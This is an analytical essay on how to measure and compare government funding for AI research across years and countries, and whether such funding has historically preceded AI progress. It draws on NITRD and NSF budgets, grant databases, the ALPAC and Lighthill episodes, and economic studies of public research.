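The OECD has kept developing Fundstat but does not appear to have extended its AI series past 2019. *Measuring governments' R&D funding response to COVID-19* (Aristodemou, Galindo-Rueda and colleagues, 2023) used Fundstat to track pandemic research. *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals* (Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues, 2025) then replaced key terms with a classifier trained on researchers' own assessments of their work. The same approach could be applied to AI if enough researchers labelled their projects.

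Commercial databases save researchers the work of collecting grant records. *Spurring Science* (Schoeberl and Dohmen, 2023), a CSET study, used one called Dimensions, which assigns a field of research to each grant. The study examined 235,692 US government grants that started between 2017 and May 2023 and found 19,459 in the field "Artificial Intelligence and Image Processing". From 2017 to 2022, AI's share held steady at 8 to 9 per cent of grants and about 8 per cent of the money.

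This differs greatly from the OECD's steep rise, though the two series overlap for only three years. The methods roughly agree for NSF, where Dimensions classifies 13 per cent of grants as AI, but it classifies only 2 per cent of NIH grants that way. The classifier probably files a cancer study that uses machine learning under cancer. Whether to count such a study as AI depends on the forecast. Outsiders can't inspect the Dimensions classification rule because it is proprietary. Schoeberl and Dohmen checked 200 random records by hand and judged the data reliable enough for their purpose, but a sample of that size would contain only about 17 AI grants, too few to measure precision or recall closely.

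Language models can read the whole abstract instead of matching terms. For *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini read the title, abstract and project terms of 58,746 NIH projects from FY2025. They told it to count a project as AI only if developing or applying AI had a substantive role, and to exclude general statistical or computing support. It counted 9,363 projects, or 15.9 per cent, with an average award of $675,129.

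Multiplying those two figures gives $6.3 billion, five times the $1.26 billion that NITRD estimates for NIH in the same year. Both could be right, because the language model's label applies to the whole award, while NITRD counts only the AI part of a medical programme. The figures would match if AI made up a fifth of the average project. Calling the $6.3 billion spending on AI research would be a serious mistake, though. Nananukul and Kejriwal describe human review of their results but report no precision or recall for the AI label.

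A good prompt can help a language model avoid some of the errors a keyword rule makes. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) classified NSF education awards with a prompt designed to stop the model giving too much weight to single words. Of its 8,715 awards, 73 had abstracts that were missing, very short or purely administrative, which left too little information for any classifier. Language models also introduce a new problem, because replacing one model with another can change the count. Anyone who switches should run the new model on every past year and on the labelled sample.

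### Grant records or a budget line

Grant records are the better choice when the definition of AI matters more than complete coverage. A forecaster of AI methods can use them to leave out medical applications, which is hard to do with a published total. For example, the Belgian fund counted €47.9 million for AI as a technical subject from 2016 to 2025, but €85.8 million for AI in all fields.

Grant records work less well for a US national total. Fundstat's two US sources, NIH and NSF, account for only 54 per cent of the AI research funding that NITRD reports for FY2024. Defence and energy make up another third. Schoeberl and Dohmen cover defence grants, and found that about a quarter of those from the Army, Navy and Air Force were for AI. But a database of competitive grants leaves out research contracts, the pay of scientists in government laboratories, and classified work.

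Grant records are also a poor guide to current funding. Naser warns that the latest quarters may be incomplete, so a fall at the end of a series may only mean that some awards have yet to appear. Awards also enter the records long after the budget request. Recorded amounts may differ from spending, too. F.R.S.-FNRS calls its figures theoretical estimates because some projects do not use all their money and some researchers leave early.

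For US forecasts, NITRD figures and grant counts work best together. NITRD gives the wider total, and a grant count tested on a labelled sample can show whether the growth NITRD reports at NIH and NSF is real. This check is most valuable for NIH, because its NITRD figures seem to be based on a fixed AI share.

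## Making the figures comparable across years and countries

A forecaster usually needs to adjust a budget line or grant count in several ways before comparing it with another year or country, and the order matters. Budget stage comes first because in the US data it can change a result more than inflation does. Inflation comes before currency conversion because otherwise a swing in the exchange rate looks like a change in research.

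### Fix the budget stage

It is best to compare actual figures with actual figures. Where only an enacted figure exists, past years give a rough correction:

Expected actual = enacted figure × average of (past actual / past enacted)

The enacted figure for federal AI research in FY2024 was $2,977.5 million, and the actual figure was $3,911.3 million, or 1.31 times as much. That ratio would be a poor correction for other years because it also reflects wider counting of AI research. Moving from enacted to actual figures doesn't normally add a third. For research on advanced wireless networks, which NITRD also counts, the enacted figure for FY2024 was $369.5 million, according to a NITRD web page, and the actual figure in NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) is $363.3 million, a ratio of 0.98.

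The names of the stages can also mislead. NITRD's "actual" figures are final budget authority, not outlays. Estimates for the current year may rest on temporary budgets. According to the FY2025 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*, the President's budget estimated FY2024 research funding by extending a stopgap funding law over the whole year. In the next edition, the President's estimate for FY2025 was 5 per cent below the FY2024 actual, although Congress had kept funding at the FY2024 level.

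European governments' budget-based research statistics record budget provisions rather than actual spending, as the data service AllThatStats points out. The closest American match is budget authority. Surveys of the organisations that do the research are more accurate, but their results take longer to appear.

### Align the fiscal years

The US fiscal year starts in October, Japan's starts in April, and South Korea's matches the calendar year. If a fiscal year covers the first m months of a calendar year, then:

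Calendar-year funding = (m / 12) × that fiscal year + ((12 − m) / 12) × the next one

Converting fiscal years to calendar years matters most when funding is changing quickly. In the United States, nine months of calendar 2024 fall in FY2024 (m = 9). Federal AI research funding for calendar 2024 is therefore 0.75 × $3,911.3 million + 0.25 × $4,191.3 million, or $3,981 million, which is 2 per cent above the FY2024 figure. In Japan, three months of calendar 2025 fall in FY2024 (m = 3). The initial AI budgets of ¥117.6 billion for FY2024 and ¥196.9 billion for FY2025 therefore give ¥177.1 billion for calendar 2025, which is 10 per cent below the FY2025 figure.

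The formula assumes that agencies use their money evenly through the year. They don't, so monthly precision would be false.

### Spread multi-year pledges

The simplest way to turn a pledge into a yearly figure is:

Yearly amount = new money / number of years

"New money" excludes anything the government had already announced. NSF divides each grant's total by its length in years to get an "annualized award size". The average research grant in its FY2025 plan was $192,400 a year for three years, or about $577,000 in total.

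Splitting a multi-year budget evenly across its years works badly for new programmes, which start slowly. India's AI mission had ₹103.7 billion for five years, or ₹20.7 billion a year. The government's revised estimate for 2024–25 was ₹1.7 billion, so an even split would have overstated that year twelvefold. A forecaster could instead assume that 5 per cent is spent in the first year, 15 per cent in the second and the rest over the last three. Those shares are guesses, and yearly budgets should replace them once published.

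### Remove inflation

To express an old figure in the prices of a later year, multiply it by the rise in a price index:

Real amount = original amount × (index in the later year / index in the original year)

NSF's total AI funding fell 9.4 per cent before adjusting for inflation, from $701.78 million in FY2021 to $635.65 million in FY2024. The size of the real fall depends on which price index is used.

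The GDP deflator, which covers prices across the whole economy, rose from 110.186 in 2021 to 125.428 in 2024, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic product (implicit price deflator)*. Two narrower indexes cover research. The index for all US research and development rose from 111.981 to 119.402, according to the Bureau's *Gross Domestic Product* data. The index for federal research outside defence rose from 108.338 to 118.290, according to its *Government Gross Investment* data. No statistical office appears to publish an index of AI salaries, so the last row of the table uses an assumed rise of 30 per cent.

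| Price index | Rise, 2021 to 2024 | FY2021 AI total in 2024 prices ($ million) | Real change to FY2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US research | 6.6% | 748.3 | −15.1% |
| Federal non-defence research | 9.2% | 766.2 | −17.0% |
| Whole economy | 13.8% | 798.9 | −20.4% |
| AI salaries (assumed) | 30.0% | 912.3 | −30.3% |

The GDP deflator shows how much the government gave up elsewhere in the economy to pay for the research, so it suits a forecast of political priorities. A research index gives a closer estimate of how much research the money bought. NSF's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics uses the GDP deflator for university research spending, but its *Higher education R&D expenditures* notes that the deflator is economy-wide and does not focus on research.

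The federal non-defence index is the best official choice for NSF's AI money, but it covers every subject from astronomy to medicine. If pay for AI researchers rose faster than pay for other scientists, NSF bought less AI research than the index implies. The 30 per cent row probably overstates this shortfall for university grants, because much of the money pays students, whose stipends don't follow salaries at AI companies.

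These indexes are for calendar years. Weighting them to match the fiscal years changes the 17.0 per cent fall to 17.2 per cent, which is too little to matter here.

The budget stage matters much more, because NSF's FY2024 total is only a plan. NITRD's actual figures for NSF in the two years ($673.6 million and $824.9 million) show a real increase of 12 per cent when adjusted with the federal non-defence index. Supplemental money and wider counting may explain part of that increase, but even the direction of the trend is uncertain until NSF publishes its own actual figure for FY2024.

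The deflator matters more over longer periods. The budget of CISE, NSF's computing directorate, grew by about 3.5 per cent a year in nominal terms from 2011 to the FY2024 plan, but by only about 1.6 per cent when adjusted for inflation with the same index.

### Convert currencies

A market exchange rate shows how many dollars a sum would buy. A purchasing power parity (PPP) rate shows how many dollars would buy the same things in the United States. With both rates in local currency per dollar:

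Market value = local amount / market rate

PPP value = local amount / PPP rate

The conversions below use round rates for illustration. The World Bank and the OECD publish PPP rates for each year.

| | Local amount | At the market rate | At PPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's public AI research, 2018 (Acharya and Arnold's range) | 13.5–57.5 billion yuan | $2.0–8.4 billion (about 6.8 yuan per dollar) | $3.2–13.7 billion (4.2 yuan per dollar) |
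| The European Commission's yearly AI target | €1 billion | $1.1 billion (€0.91 per dollar) | $1.5 billion (€0.67 per dollar) |

PPP raises the Chinese figure by about 60 per cent and the European one by about 36 per cent. Neither rate is right for a whole research budget. A laboratory in Beijing pays its staff and rent in local prices but buys AI chips largely at world prices. If w is the share of the budget that goes on things with local prices, a mixed conversion is:

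Mixed value = w × PPP value + (1 − w) × market value

With w at 0.7, the Chinese range becomes $2.8–12.1 billion and the European target $1.4 billion. For a computing centre, w might be only 0.2. The EU's gigafactory plan, with up to €10 billion of public money, would then be worth about $11.8 billion, compared with $14.9 billion at PPP. Using PPP for a purchase of processors would overstate how much computing power the money can buy.

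PPP may overstate the research side too. Official rates reflect the prices of everything an economy produces, including haircuts and housing. Leading AI researchers can move abroad, so their pay is likely to be closer to world levels than a hairdresser's. The gap between w = 0.7 and w = 0.2 is therefore a reasonable error range when a budget's contents are unknown.

To compare funding over several years, the forecaster should remove inflation in the local currency and then convert every year at one fixed exchange rate. Japan's ¥196.9 billion is worth $1.79 billion at ¥110 to the dollar and $1.31 billion at ¥150. If each year were converted at its own rate, that fall in the yen would look like a 27 per cent cut in research funding.

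### Remove double counting

When several funders pay for one programme, the same money can appear in more than one published figure:

Combined total = sum of the published figures − repeated amounts

Suppose the EU pays €5 billion towards the gigafactories and national governments together pay another €5 billion. The European Commission announces a €10 billion programme, the EU budget lists its €5 billion, and national budgets list the other €5 billion. The published figures add up to €20 billion, but total funding is only €10 billion, so a forecaster who adds them needs to subtract the €10 billion that was counted twice.

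National co-funding belongs in a total for Europe as a whole but not in one for the EU institutions. The easiest rule is to record each euro once, under the budget that first supplied it. The €1.7 billion that the supercomputing body EuroHPC JU receives from Horizon Europe would then count under Horizon Europe.

Surveys of research performers need the same care, since a German university's spending may include an EU grant.

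### Scale the figure if the question needs it

A forecast of new AI methods needs the absolute amount, because a small country's research doesn't count for more just because the country is small. Forecasts of political commitment are different, and there a share is more useful:

Share = AI research funding / GDP or total research funding

Public AI funding looks larger or smaller depending on the total it is compared with. In his analysis for SSTI, a US non-profit concerned with science and economic development, Gowder puts federal research funding in FY2025 at $194 billion. NITRD's figure of $4,191.3 million for AI is 2.2 per cent of that. Gowder reports elsewhere that all research carried out in the United States, including by companies, cost nearly $1 trillion in 2024. Federal AI funding that year was about 0.4 per cent of this larger total, which had doubled in ten years without adjusting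 for inflation. If public AI funding had grown by half over the same decade, its share would have fallen by a quarter.

Calculating a share requires no exchange rate if the numerator and denominator are both in local currency. This makes shares more reliable than dollar amounts for comparing countries, provided the question is about shares.

### Join two series at a break

When an agency changes how it counts, a forecaster can sometimes join the old series to the new one. This is called splicing, and it requires at least one overlap year with a figure from each series:

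Adjusted old figure = old figure × (new figure for the overlap year / old figure for the overlap year)

The higher of NITRD's two totals for FY2024 is 1.31 times the lower. Multiplying the FY2023 actual of $3,121.9 million by this ratio gives $4,101 million. Federal AI research funding would then have fallen by 5 per cent in FY2024, whereas without splicing it rose by 25 per cent.

Neither result is right. The ratio of 1.31 includes the change from enacted to actual figures, but the FY2023 figure was already an actual. The ratio should reflect only the wider counting, which added roughly $360 million. Without that addition, the FY2024 total would have been about $3,551 million, so the better ratio is $3,911.3 million / $3,551 million, or 1.10. The adjusted FY2023 figure is then about $3,440 million, and growth is about 14 per cent. These figures are still approximate, because other recounting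 may be hidden in the totals.

Splicing also assumes that the old count missed the same share of the money every year, which is often false when coverage has changed. The newer total includes AI money in several programmes of the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, which Congress created in 2022. Scaling up the FY2021 total would therefore add money for an agency that did not yet exist. Subtracting the new programmes from the later figures, or leaving the break in place, is better in such cases.

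The ratio also differs between agencies. For FY2024 it was 2.21 for energy, 1.37 for NSF, 1.20 for the National Institutes of Health and 1.13 for defence. A forecaster who applied 1.31 to each agency would overstate earlier defence spending and might badly understate earlier energy spending. Splicing each agency's figures separately avoids this, but only if each ratio reflects a change in counting.

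Sometimes no overlap exists. NITRD first collected its wireless figures for the FY2021 report and warns that they are not comparable with earlier reporting, so the series should start with that report.

### Test for relabelling

Relabelling occurs when an agency counts existing work as AI without funding any more of it. A price index can't correct for that. Three comparisons can help to detect it:

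- **The parent budget.** If the AI total rises while the agency's whole budget stays level or falls, the agency has either cut other subjects or relabelled them. The cuts should be visible somewhere.
- **The number of AI awards.** A real increase should produce more AI grants or larger ones, according to a classification rule that stays the same.
- **The project texts.** If readers who don't know the dates find no more AI in the newer abstracts, the increase is probably a matter of labels.

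NSF's plans and requests are a good example for the first comparison. The agency-wide figures come from its FY2027 request and from *Research Infrastructure (RI) Funding, by Account and Activity*, a table in its FY2026 request.

| $ million | FY2024 plan | FY2025 plan | FY2026 request | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 635.65 | 965.18 | 655.23 | 655.23 |
| All of NSF | 9,060.00 | 8,826.00 | 3,903.15 | 3,963.15 |
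| AI's share | 7.0% | 10.9% | 16.8% | 16.5% |

The 52 per cent jump in the FY2025 plan looks suspicious, because NSF has not shown which subjects lost the $330 million.

The FY2027 request is harder to judge. Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reported that the FY2026 request would maintain AI and quantum funding "at current levels", and the FY2027 request has the same AI figure. But that figure is 32 per cent below the FY2025 plan, while the whole agency's budget falls by 55 per cent. AI's share rises because everything else falls by 58 per cent. The higher share could reflect real protection for AI, relabelling, or some of each.

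The CISE figures give stronger grounds for doubt. The directorate spent $1,007.13 million in FY2021, according to NSF's *Summary Table* for FY2023. AI made up 34 per cent of that and 35 per cent of the FY2024 plan, so the share shows no sign of relabelling between those years. In the FY2026 request, AI's share rises to 82 per cent ($284.54 million of an apparent $346.27 million), which would leave only $61.73 million for the rest of computing, about a tenth of the FY2024 amount.

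If the infrastructure request for CISE was the same in FY2026 as in FY2027 ($96.19 million), that remainder is too small to cover even the directorate's computing facilities, and NSF must have counted at least $34 million of infrastructure as AI. NSF's AI total includes computing and data, so this is allowed, but part of the "protected" AI money could then be for machines that also serve other sciences.

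The number of awards offers a clearer test, but only once NSF has made its FY2027 awards, which it had not done when it wrote the request. NSF expected to make 5,800 research grants under the FY2025 plan and 2,100 under the request, with the average grant's annual value 14 per cent higher. The commercial database Dimensions classifies about 13 per cent of NSF grants as AI, or roughly 750 of the 5,800. If AI grants fell only in line with AI funding and their average size rose by 14 per cent, about 450 would remain. If NSF cut AI as deeply as everything else and relabelled other work to fill the gap, there would be about 270. Applying the Dimensions classification to the new awards could distinguish these cases, even if researchers changed their wording somewhat. If Congress provided a larger budget, a forecaster would recalculate both numbers.

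NSF's own description is the only evidence so far about the project texts. The FY2026 and FY2027 chapters on AI have the same three parts and the same total. But the NSF chapter for FY2027 adds work on AI for science and on AI combined with quantum technology, automated laboratories, and a national computing resource that goes beyond its pilot. Either each activity gets less money or NSF now counts other existing work as AI. The request is therefore good evidence that the administration ranks AI above other sciences, but not that the amount of AI research would hold steady.

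### Compare three funders

A forecaster can compare recent figures for the United States, South Korea and the EU institutions. China is left out because its only usable estimate is for 2018 and runs from $2.0 billion to $13.7 billion across the two exchange rates, which is wide enough to be consistent with almost any result of the comparison.

The US figure is NITRD's $4.19 billion for FY2025, an estimate from the enacted budget. Its low value counts only core AI, the programmes whose main subject is AI. Its high value allows for another upward revision of 31 per cent. South Korea's figure is the 2.4 trillion won that press reports imply for AI research in the 2026 budget. Its low value converts half of that amount at a market rate of 1,400 won to the dollar, on the assumption that the other half is for equipment. Its high value converts the full amount at a PPP rate of 800. The EU figure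 is the Commission's target of €1 billion a year. Because targets are unreliable, its low value is half the target, converted at the market rate, and its high value is one and a half times the target, converted at the PPP rate. The central values for South Korea and the EU use the mixed conversion with w at 0.7.

| $ billion a year | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | 2.4 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
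| South Korea | 0.9 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| EU institutions | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

The figures are not all from the same year. One year of inflation is small compared with these ranges, but South Korea's whole AI budget more than tripled in 2026, so using that year makes the country's funding look high relative to the others.

Even the narrowest US count exceeds the highest EU value, so the United States ranks ahead of the EU institutions whichever figures are used. This does not show that the United States spends more than Europe as a whole, because the EU row leaves out national research budgets, for which no comparable total exists.

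The United States spends more than South Korea when both are counted the same way. With broad counts, the United States spends at least $4.2 billion and South Korea at most $3.0 billion. With narrow counts, the figures are $2.4 billion and at most $1.5 billion. A forecaster can't establish this ranking from the table alone, because the two countries' ranges overlap when a narrow American count is compared with a broad Korean one.

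South Korea probably ranks ahead of the EU institutions, but not under every assumption. If half of the Korean money is for equipment and the EU meets its target, the mixed conversion gives $1.3 billion for South Korea's research and $1.4 billion for the EU.

Scaling by GDP changes the order. South Korea spends about 0.09 per cent of its GDP of roughly 2,600 trillion won on public AI research, while the United States spends about 0.014 per cent of its GDP of roughly $30 trillion. South Korea stays ahead even if half of its money is for equipment and is excluded, and the US figure rises by 31 per cent. The shares for the United States and the EU institutions, the latter measured against EU GDP of roughly €18 trillion, are so close that their order is uncertain at the edges of their ranges.

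## Has public funding predicted AI progress?

Even a funding series that is comparable across years and countries helps with forecasting only if changes in funding have come before changes in progress, and in AI they usually haven't. Governments have tended to raise or cut funding in response to results they had seen, and their largest programmes backed methods that later lost ground. There is better evidence that funding precedes progress in public research generally, but the delays are long, often around ten years.

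### The cuts after 1966 and 1973

In the 1950s the US government began paying for research on machine translation, mostly from Russian into English. The sponsors were the Department of Defense, the CIA and NSF. In 1964 their joint group set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which reported in November 1966 that the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation in ten years. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, went through the committee's own breakdown and put spending on American translation research nearer $12–13 million. The official total was too broad because it also included work in Britain, a linguistics project with little connection to translation, and military grants that seem to have gone largely on computer equipment.

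ALPAC thought the results were poor. The Air Force's translation system took 109 days to deliver an edited document, while outside contractors took 65 days or more. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", and substantial US funding for it stopped for about twenty years.

But the decline had started before the report. According to Hutchins, government-backed projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown University, whose system ALPAC criticised most directly, had received no funding since 1963. Wayne State University's project continued until 1972 and the University of Texas's until 1975. Yearly funding figures would therefore have shown a decline over more than a decade, with no sudden drop in 1966.

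A forecaster who predicted slow progress from the falling machine translation budgets in 1967 would have been roughly right. But sponsors had cut the money because progress was already slow, so the forecaster could have made the same prediction by reading a few translations. Nobody can say how much faster the field would have moved with more money. It revived in the 1980s with new approaches, as Hutchins recounts in *Machine Translation*. Later that decade IBM, a private company, used the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament to develop the statistical method that displaced translation by hand-written rules.

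Britain's cut had a similar cause. A grant from the Science Research Council, the main public funder of university science, helped found Edinburgh University's department of machine intelligence in the 1960s. By the early 1970s the council was worried that British AI was not delivering what researchers had promised, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). It asked James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, to assess it. The council also had to consider Edinburgh's request for a DEC-10, the computer that most American AI researchers used, according to the overview in *Lighthill Report* that accompanies a copy of his report (Lighthill, 1973).

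Lighthill argued that AI methods worked on small, artificial problems but would fail on real ones, where the number of possibilities to search grows explosively. The American AI pioneer John McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, criticized Lighthill for referring to many authors but to no specific papers. The council still cut its support, and British AI shrank to a few universities. Accounts rarely give the size of the cut, so it is hard to relate that size to what followed.

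The smaller British field still produced important work during the funding slump. By 1977 Edinburgh researchers had written a fast version of Prolog, a programming language based on logic, for the DEC-10 computer. A few years later Japan relied partly on this work when it made logic programming the basis of its own AI programme, one of the larger surges of public money in AI's history.

### The surge of the 1980s

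By about 1980, expert systems had begun to make money. These programs apply if-then rules that programmers collect from human specialists. The computer maker Digital Equipment used one to check customers' orders. Japan started its Fifth Generation project in 1982, and the United States and Britain started their own projects in 1983, partly because they feared being left behind.

| Programme | Approximate cost | Aims | Results |
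|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan, 1982–1992 | ¥54 billion ($400 million) | Parallel computers for logical reasoning, able to use language and expert knowledge | Working machines and software, but few users and hardly any commercial products |
| Strategic Computing, United States, 1983–1993 | $1 billion | Machine intelligence for the armed forces, including a self-driving vehicle, a pilot's assistant and a naval planning system | Demonstrations, some useful planning software and advances in parallel computing, but no general machine intelligence |
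| Alvey, Britain, 1983–1988 | £350 million, of which £200 million was public | A stronger computer industry through joint research on chips, software, expert systems and user interfaces | Good research and new links between companies and universities, but little gain in competitiveness |

In each case the money followed progress, as governments reacted to the success of expert systems and to each other. A forecaster who treated the spending as a leading indicator would have expected rapid advances in machine reasoning by the early 1990s. Instead, the market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, and DARPA, which ran Strategic Computing, cut back much of its AI work soon afterwards. Expert systems remained in use, but they did not lead to the systems that later transformed the field.

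Strategic Computing did support neural networks, the approach behind today's AI, but only as a sideline that its total budget would not have shown. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. Carnegie Mellon University used money from the programme to build a van for self-driving research, and in 1989 a researcher there used a small neural network to steer it.

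The University of Chicago opinion piece *Federal budget cuts threaten to decimate America's AI superiority* credits over $1 billion of federal money since the 1980s with creating technologies that AI chip makers and cloud companies now rely on. This is partly fair, because research on parallel computing taught engineers how to divide a calculation among many processors. However, the processors that first made large neural networks practical were graphics chips, and the games industry had paid for much of their development. A forecaster in 1990 could hardly have guessed from DARPA's budget that the useful hardware would come from that industry about twenty years later.

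### The small grants behind deep learning

While the big programmes concentrated on rules and logic, a few public funders supported neural networks. The US Office of Naval Research and a private foundation helped fund the work behind the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard method for training these networks. A German public research grant supported the 1997 paper on long short-term memory, a type of network companies later used for speech recognition and translation. NSF paid for some of the theory, including the Pittsburgh project of 1989.

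The best-known case is the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which is funded by governments and private donors. It helped bring Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 paper, to Toronto in 1987. In 2004 it started a programme on neural computation, led by Hinton, when many AI researchers considered the subject a dead end. The programme mainly paid for a small group to meet, exchange ideas and train students. It seems to have cost no more than about C$1 million a year, though estimates differ.

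In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won a major image-recognition contest with a neural network. Its error rate was about 15 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. Large public sums came afterwards. Canada launched its national AI strategy in 2017, with C$125 million for CIFAR to manage, and the US government first reported AI as a separate category of computing research in its FY2020 budget request.

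This is the best example of public funding preceding AI progress, but it is poor support for basing forecasts on total funding. CIFAR's C$1 million a year was less than 0.2 per cent of what NSF's computing directorate received in 2011. Doubling it might have mattered a great deal to AI, but no official series would have shown the change. It would also have been hard to identify this programme in advance among the many small ones that led to no progress.

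Companies also contributed, including Bell Labs, which developed neural networks that read handwritten digits in the late 1980s. The public money came from several countries, which weakens the claim in the University of Chicago piece that generative AI "sprouted from NSF-funded" university research. NSF supported part of the relevant work, but Canadian grants supported some of the most important steps, so even a perfect data series on NSF funding would leave out important public support.

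### What economists have found about public research

A few episodes can't show how much public research matters, because governments choose what to fund. If they favour promising fields, funding and progress will rise together even if the funding has no effect. Economists therefore look for changes in funding that are largely unrelated to how promising a field is.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, found such changes in NIH's rules for awarding medical research grants. Review committees, each covering a scientific topic, rank the applications they receive. Each institute, which usually covers a disease, then funds its applications in order of rank until its budget runs out. Luck plays a large part in which applications near the cut-off get funded. In the paper's simplified example, the cancer institute has five applications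 on cell signalling and five on tumour physiology near the cut-off, each for $2 million. It has money for five of them, so each topic would get $5 million on average. The institute funds two on cell signalling and three on tumour physiology, although the reviewers' average scores for the two groups are the same. Cell signalling therefore gets $1 million less than the average, and tumour physiology $1 million more.

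They used these windfalls to estimate the effect of funding on later patents, linking 153,076 grants from 1980 to 2005 with patents up to 2012. An extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more patents by private companies, or roughly one patent for every two or three grants. Half of these patents were for a different disease from the one the grant had targeted. Only 20 per cent of the grants from 1980–1985 produced research relevant to a patent within ten years, though the share approached 40 per cent for grants from the early 1990s. Even after twenty years, fewer than 5 per cent of grants had led to research cited in a patent on an approved drug.

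Results from one agency may not apply to public research as a whole, as Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) studied the whole US economy. They examined every major change since the Second World War in Congress's research funding for the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA, NIH and NSF. They selected the changes whose causes seemed unrelated to other influences on productivity, and followed the economy for 15 years after each one.

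A 1 per cent increase in the government's accumulated stock of non-defence research eventually raised business productivity (output that more labour or capital can't explain) by about 0.2 per cent. The gain became clear only after 8 to 15 years. Part of it came from public infrastructure, which also grew after these increases, and the direct effect of the research was closer to 0.11 per cent. At that rate, doubling the whole stock would raise productivity by about 8 per cent. Doubling is far outside the range of the changes studied, but the calculation shows why a forecaster should not expect a few years of higher funding to produce a visible jump in productivity.

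Leaving out NASA, which accounted for most of the extra money, gave a similar effect with much more uncertainty, so the result may not depend on the space race. Fieldhouse and Mertens found no lasting gain from defence research within 15 years. Secrecy may slow the spread of military technology, and more of the defence money went to development than to basic research. They also say the gains may take longer to appear.

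Another approach is to count how often inventions draw on public research. In *Government-funded research increasingly fuels innovation*, Fleming, Greene and colleagues (2019) examined all US patents by American inventors since 1926. They counted a patent as relying on federal research if the government owned it, if it acknowledged federal support, or if it cited a patent or paper that did. The share of patents relying on federal research peaked at 30.0 per cent in 2011 and was 28.2 per cent in 2017. Among patents held by venture-backed firms from 1976 to 2016, the share was 34.6 per cent, compared with 21.7 per cent of all corporate patents.

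These shares show that public research is widely used, but they don't measure its effect. They include a patent whether the paper it cites was essential or incidental, and another funder might have paid for the same work. Fleming and colleagues say they have no estimate of what would have happened without the money. For example, the Department of Defense supported 6.2 per cent of American inventions in 2017, more than any other agency and over twice NSF's 2.9 per cent, yet Fieldhouse and Mertens found no lasting gain in productivity from defence funding.

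### How much of this carries over to AI

The basic finding probably applies to AI too. Public research tends to be useful, often outside the field it was funded to advance and usually after several years. AI's borrowing from statistics, neuroscience and graphics hardware closely resembles the spillovers from research on one disease to another.

The delay could be shorter in AI, because researchers post papers and code as soon as they are ready and a new algorithm doesn't need clinical trials. But even a quick success took eight years to go from an idea to a mass-market product, not counting the earlier years of funding. In 2014 a group in Montreal introduced attention, which lets a translation system concentrate on the relevant words in a sentence. Google researchers built the transformer around it in 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT, which uses a transformer, in 2022.

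The sizes of these effects don't carry over to AI. Productivity and drug patents don't measure what AI systems can do, and a company can train a much better model without patenting anything. The public share of spending also differs. NIH paid for 28 per cent of US medical research in 2008, but companies now pay for nearly all the work of training large models, so the same percentage increase in public money raises total spending by a much smaller percentage.

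The defence result does not justify giving DARPA's AI money a weight of zero. Fieldhouse and Mertens call their estimates for defence inconclusive, and those estimates include a great deal of weapons development that has little in common with DARPA's AI research. The choice of weight matters because defence agencies fund 30 per cent of core federal AI research.

One study, *Can Public R&D Drive AI Innovation?*, has looked at AI directly. Evgenidis, Fasianos and Papapanagiotou (2025) compared public research spending with AI patents in regions of Europe, including Britain, from 2003 to 2021. To avoid mistaking governments' preference for strong regions for an effect of spending, they used changes in national defence research budgets, which depend more on wars and threats than on local conditions. They assumed that these changes affect a region more if it had a larger share of public employees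 in 2002. They found that 10 per cent more public research spending in a region led to 2.7 per cent more AI patents per person the following year.

That result is encouraging, but a forecaster should not use it in a model of AI progress. The spending covers all subjects, so the estimate does not isolate the effect of AI grants. Showing that AI responds differently from other technologies would require the same estimate for non-AI patents. The one-year delay is also suspiciously short for research to lead to an invention and then a patent, since the American studies found delays of many years. Defence contractors who work on imaging or speech might file more patents when military budgets rise, even if other public research does not change. Without the adjustment for defence budgets, the estimated effect was only 0.5 per cent, so most of the reported effect depends on that method being sound.

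The patents are also a weak measure of AI. The sorting program labelled 208,634 patents as AI, about 15 per cent of those it examined for the period, and the most informative words for sorting them were "method", "data" and "image". The yearly number of patents labelled as AI grew by 83 per cent from 2003 to 2021, or 3.4 per cent a year. AI changed enormously in those years, so a measure that grew this slowly must miss most of the change. The effect of public spending was borderline insignificant until 2014 and clear only afterwards. Evgenidis and colleagues read this as public research becoming more effective. The shift could equally reflect companies' sudden interest in deep learning, which made it easier to turn any research into an AI patent.

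Funding acknowledgements in AI papers would be a more direct source. CSET used them for its forecasting question, but only to look for Defense Department grants. Nobody seems to have traced the methods inside leading AI systems back to their funders, as Fleming and colleagues did for patents. This would be worth doing because the answer depends on how far back one looks. The transformer paper came from Google and would count as private research. But the acknowledgements in the attention paper it built on list CIFAR and several Canadian public funders, so including that earlier paper would make the work partly public. Both papers were about machine translation, which American agencies had largely abandoned after ALPAC.

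There is no good estimate of how AI grants affect output either. The NIH method is hard to copy at NSF, where programme officers have more freedom to depart from reviewers' rankings, so no sharp cutoff in the rankings separates funded applicants from unfunded ones.

### Flat budgets and rising capability

Recent years are a simple test of whether public funding tracks AI progress year to year. NSF's AI funding was roughly flat from FY2021 to FY2024. NSF's own figures show a fall from $702 million to a planned $636 million, while NITRD's show some growth.

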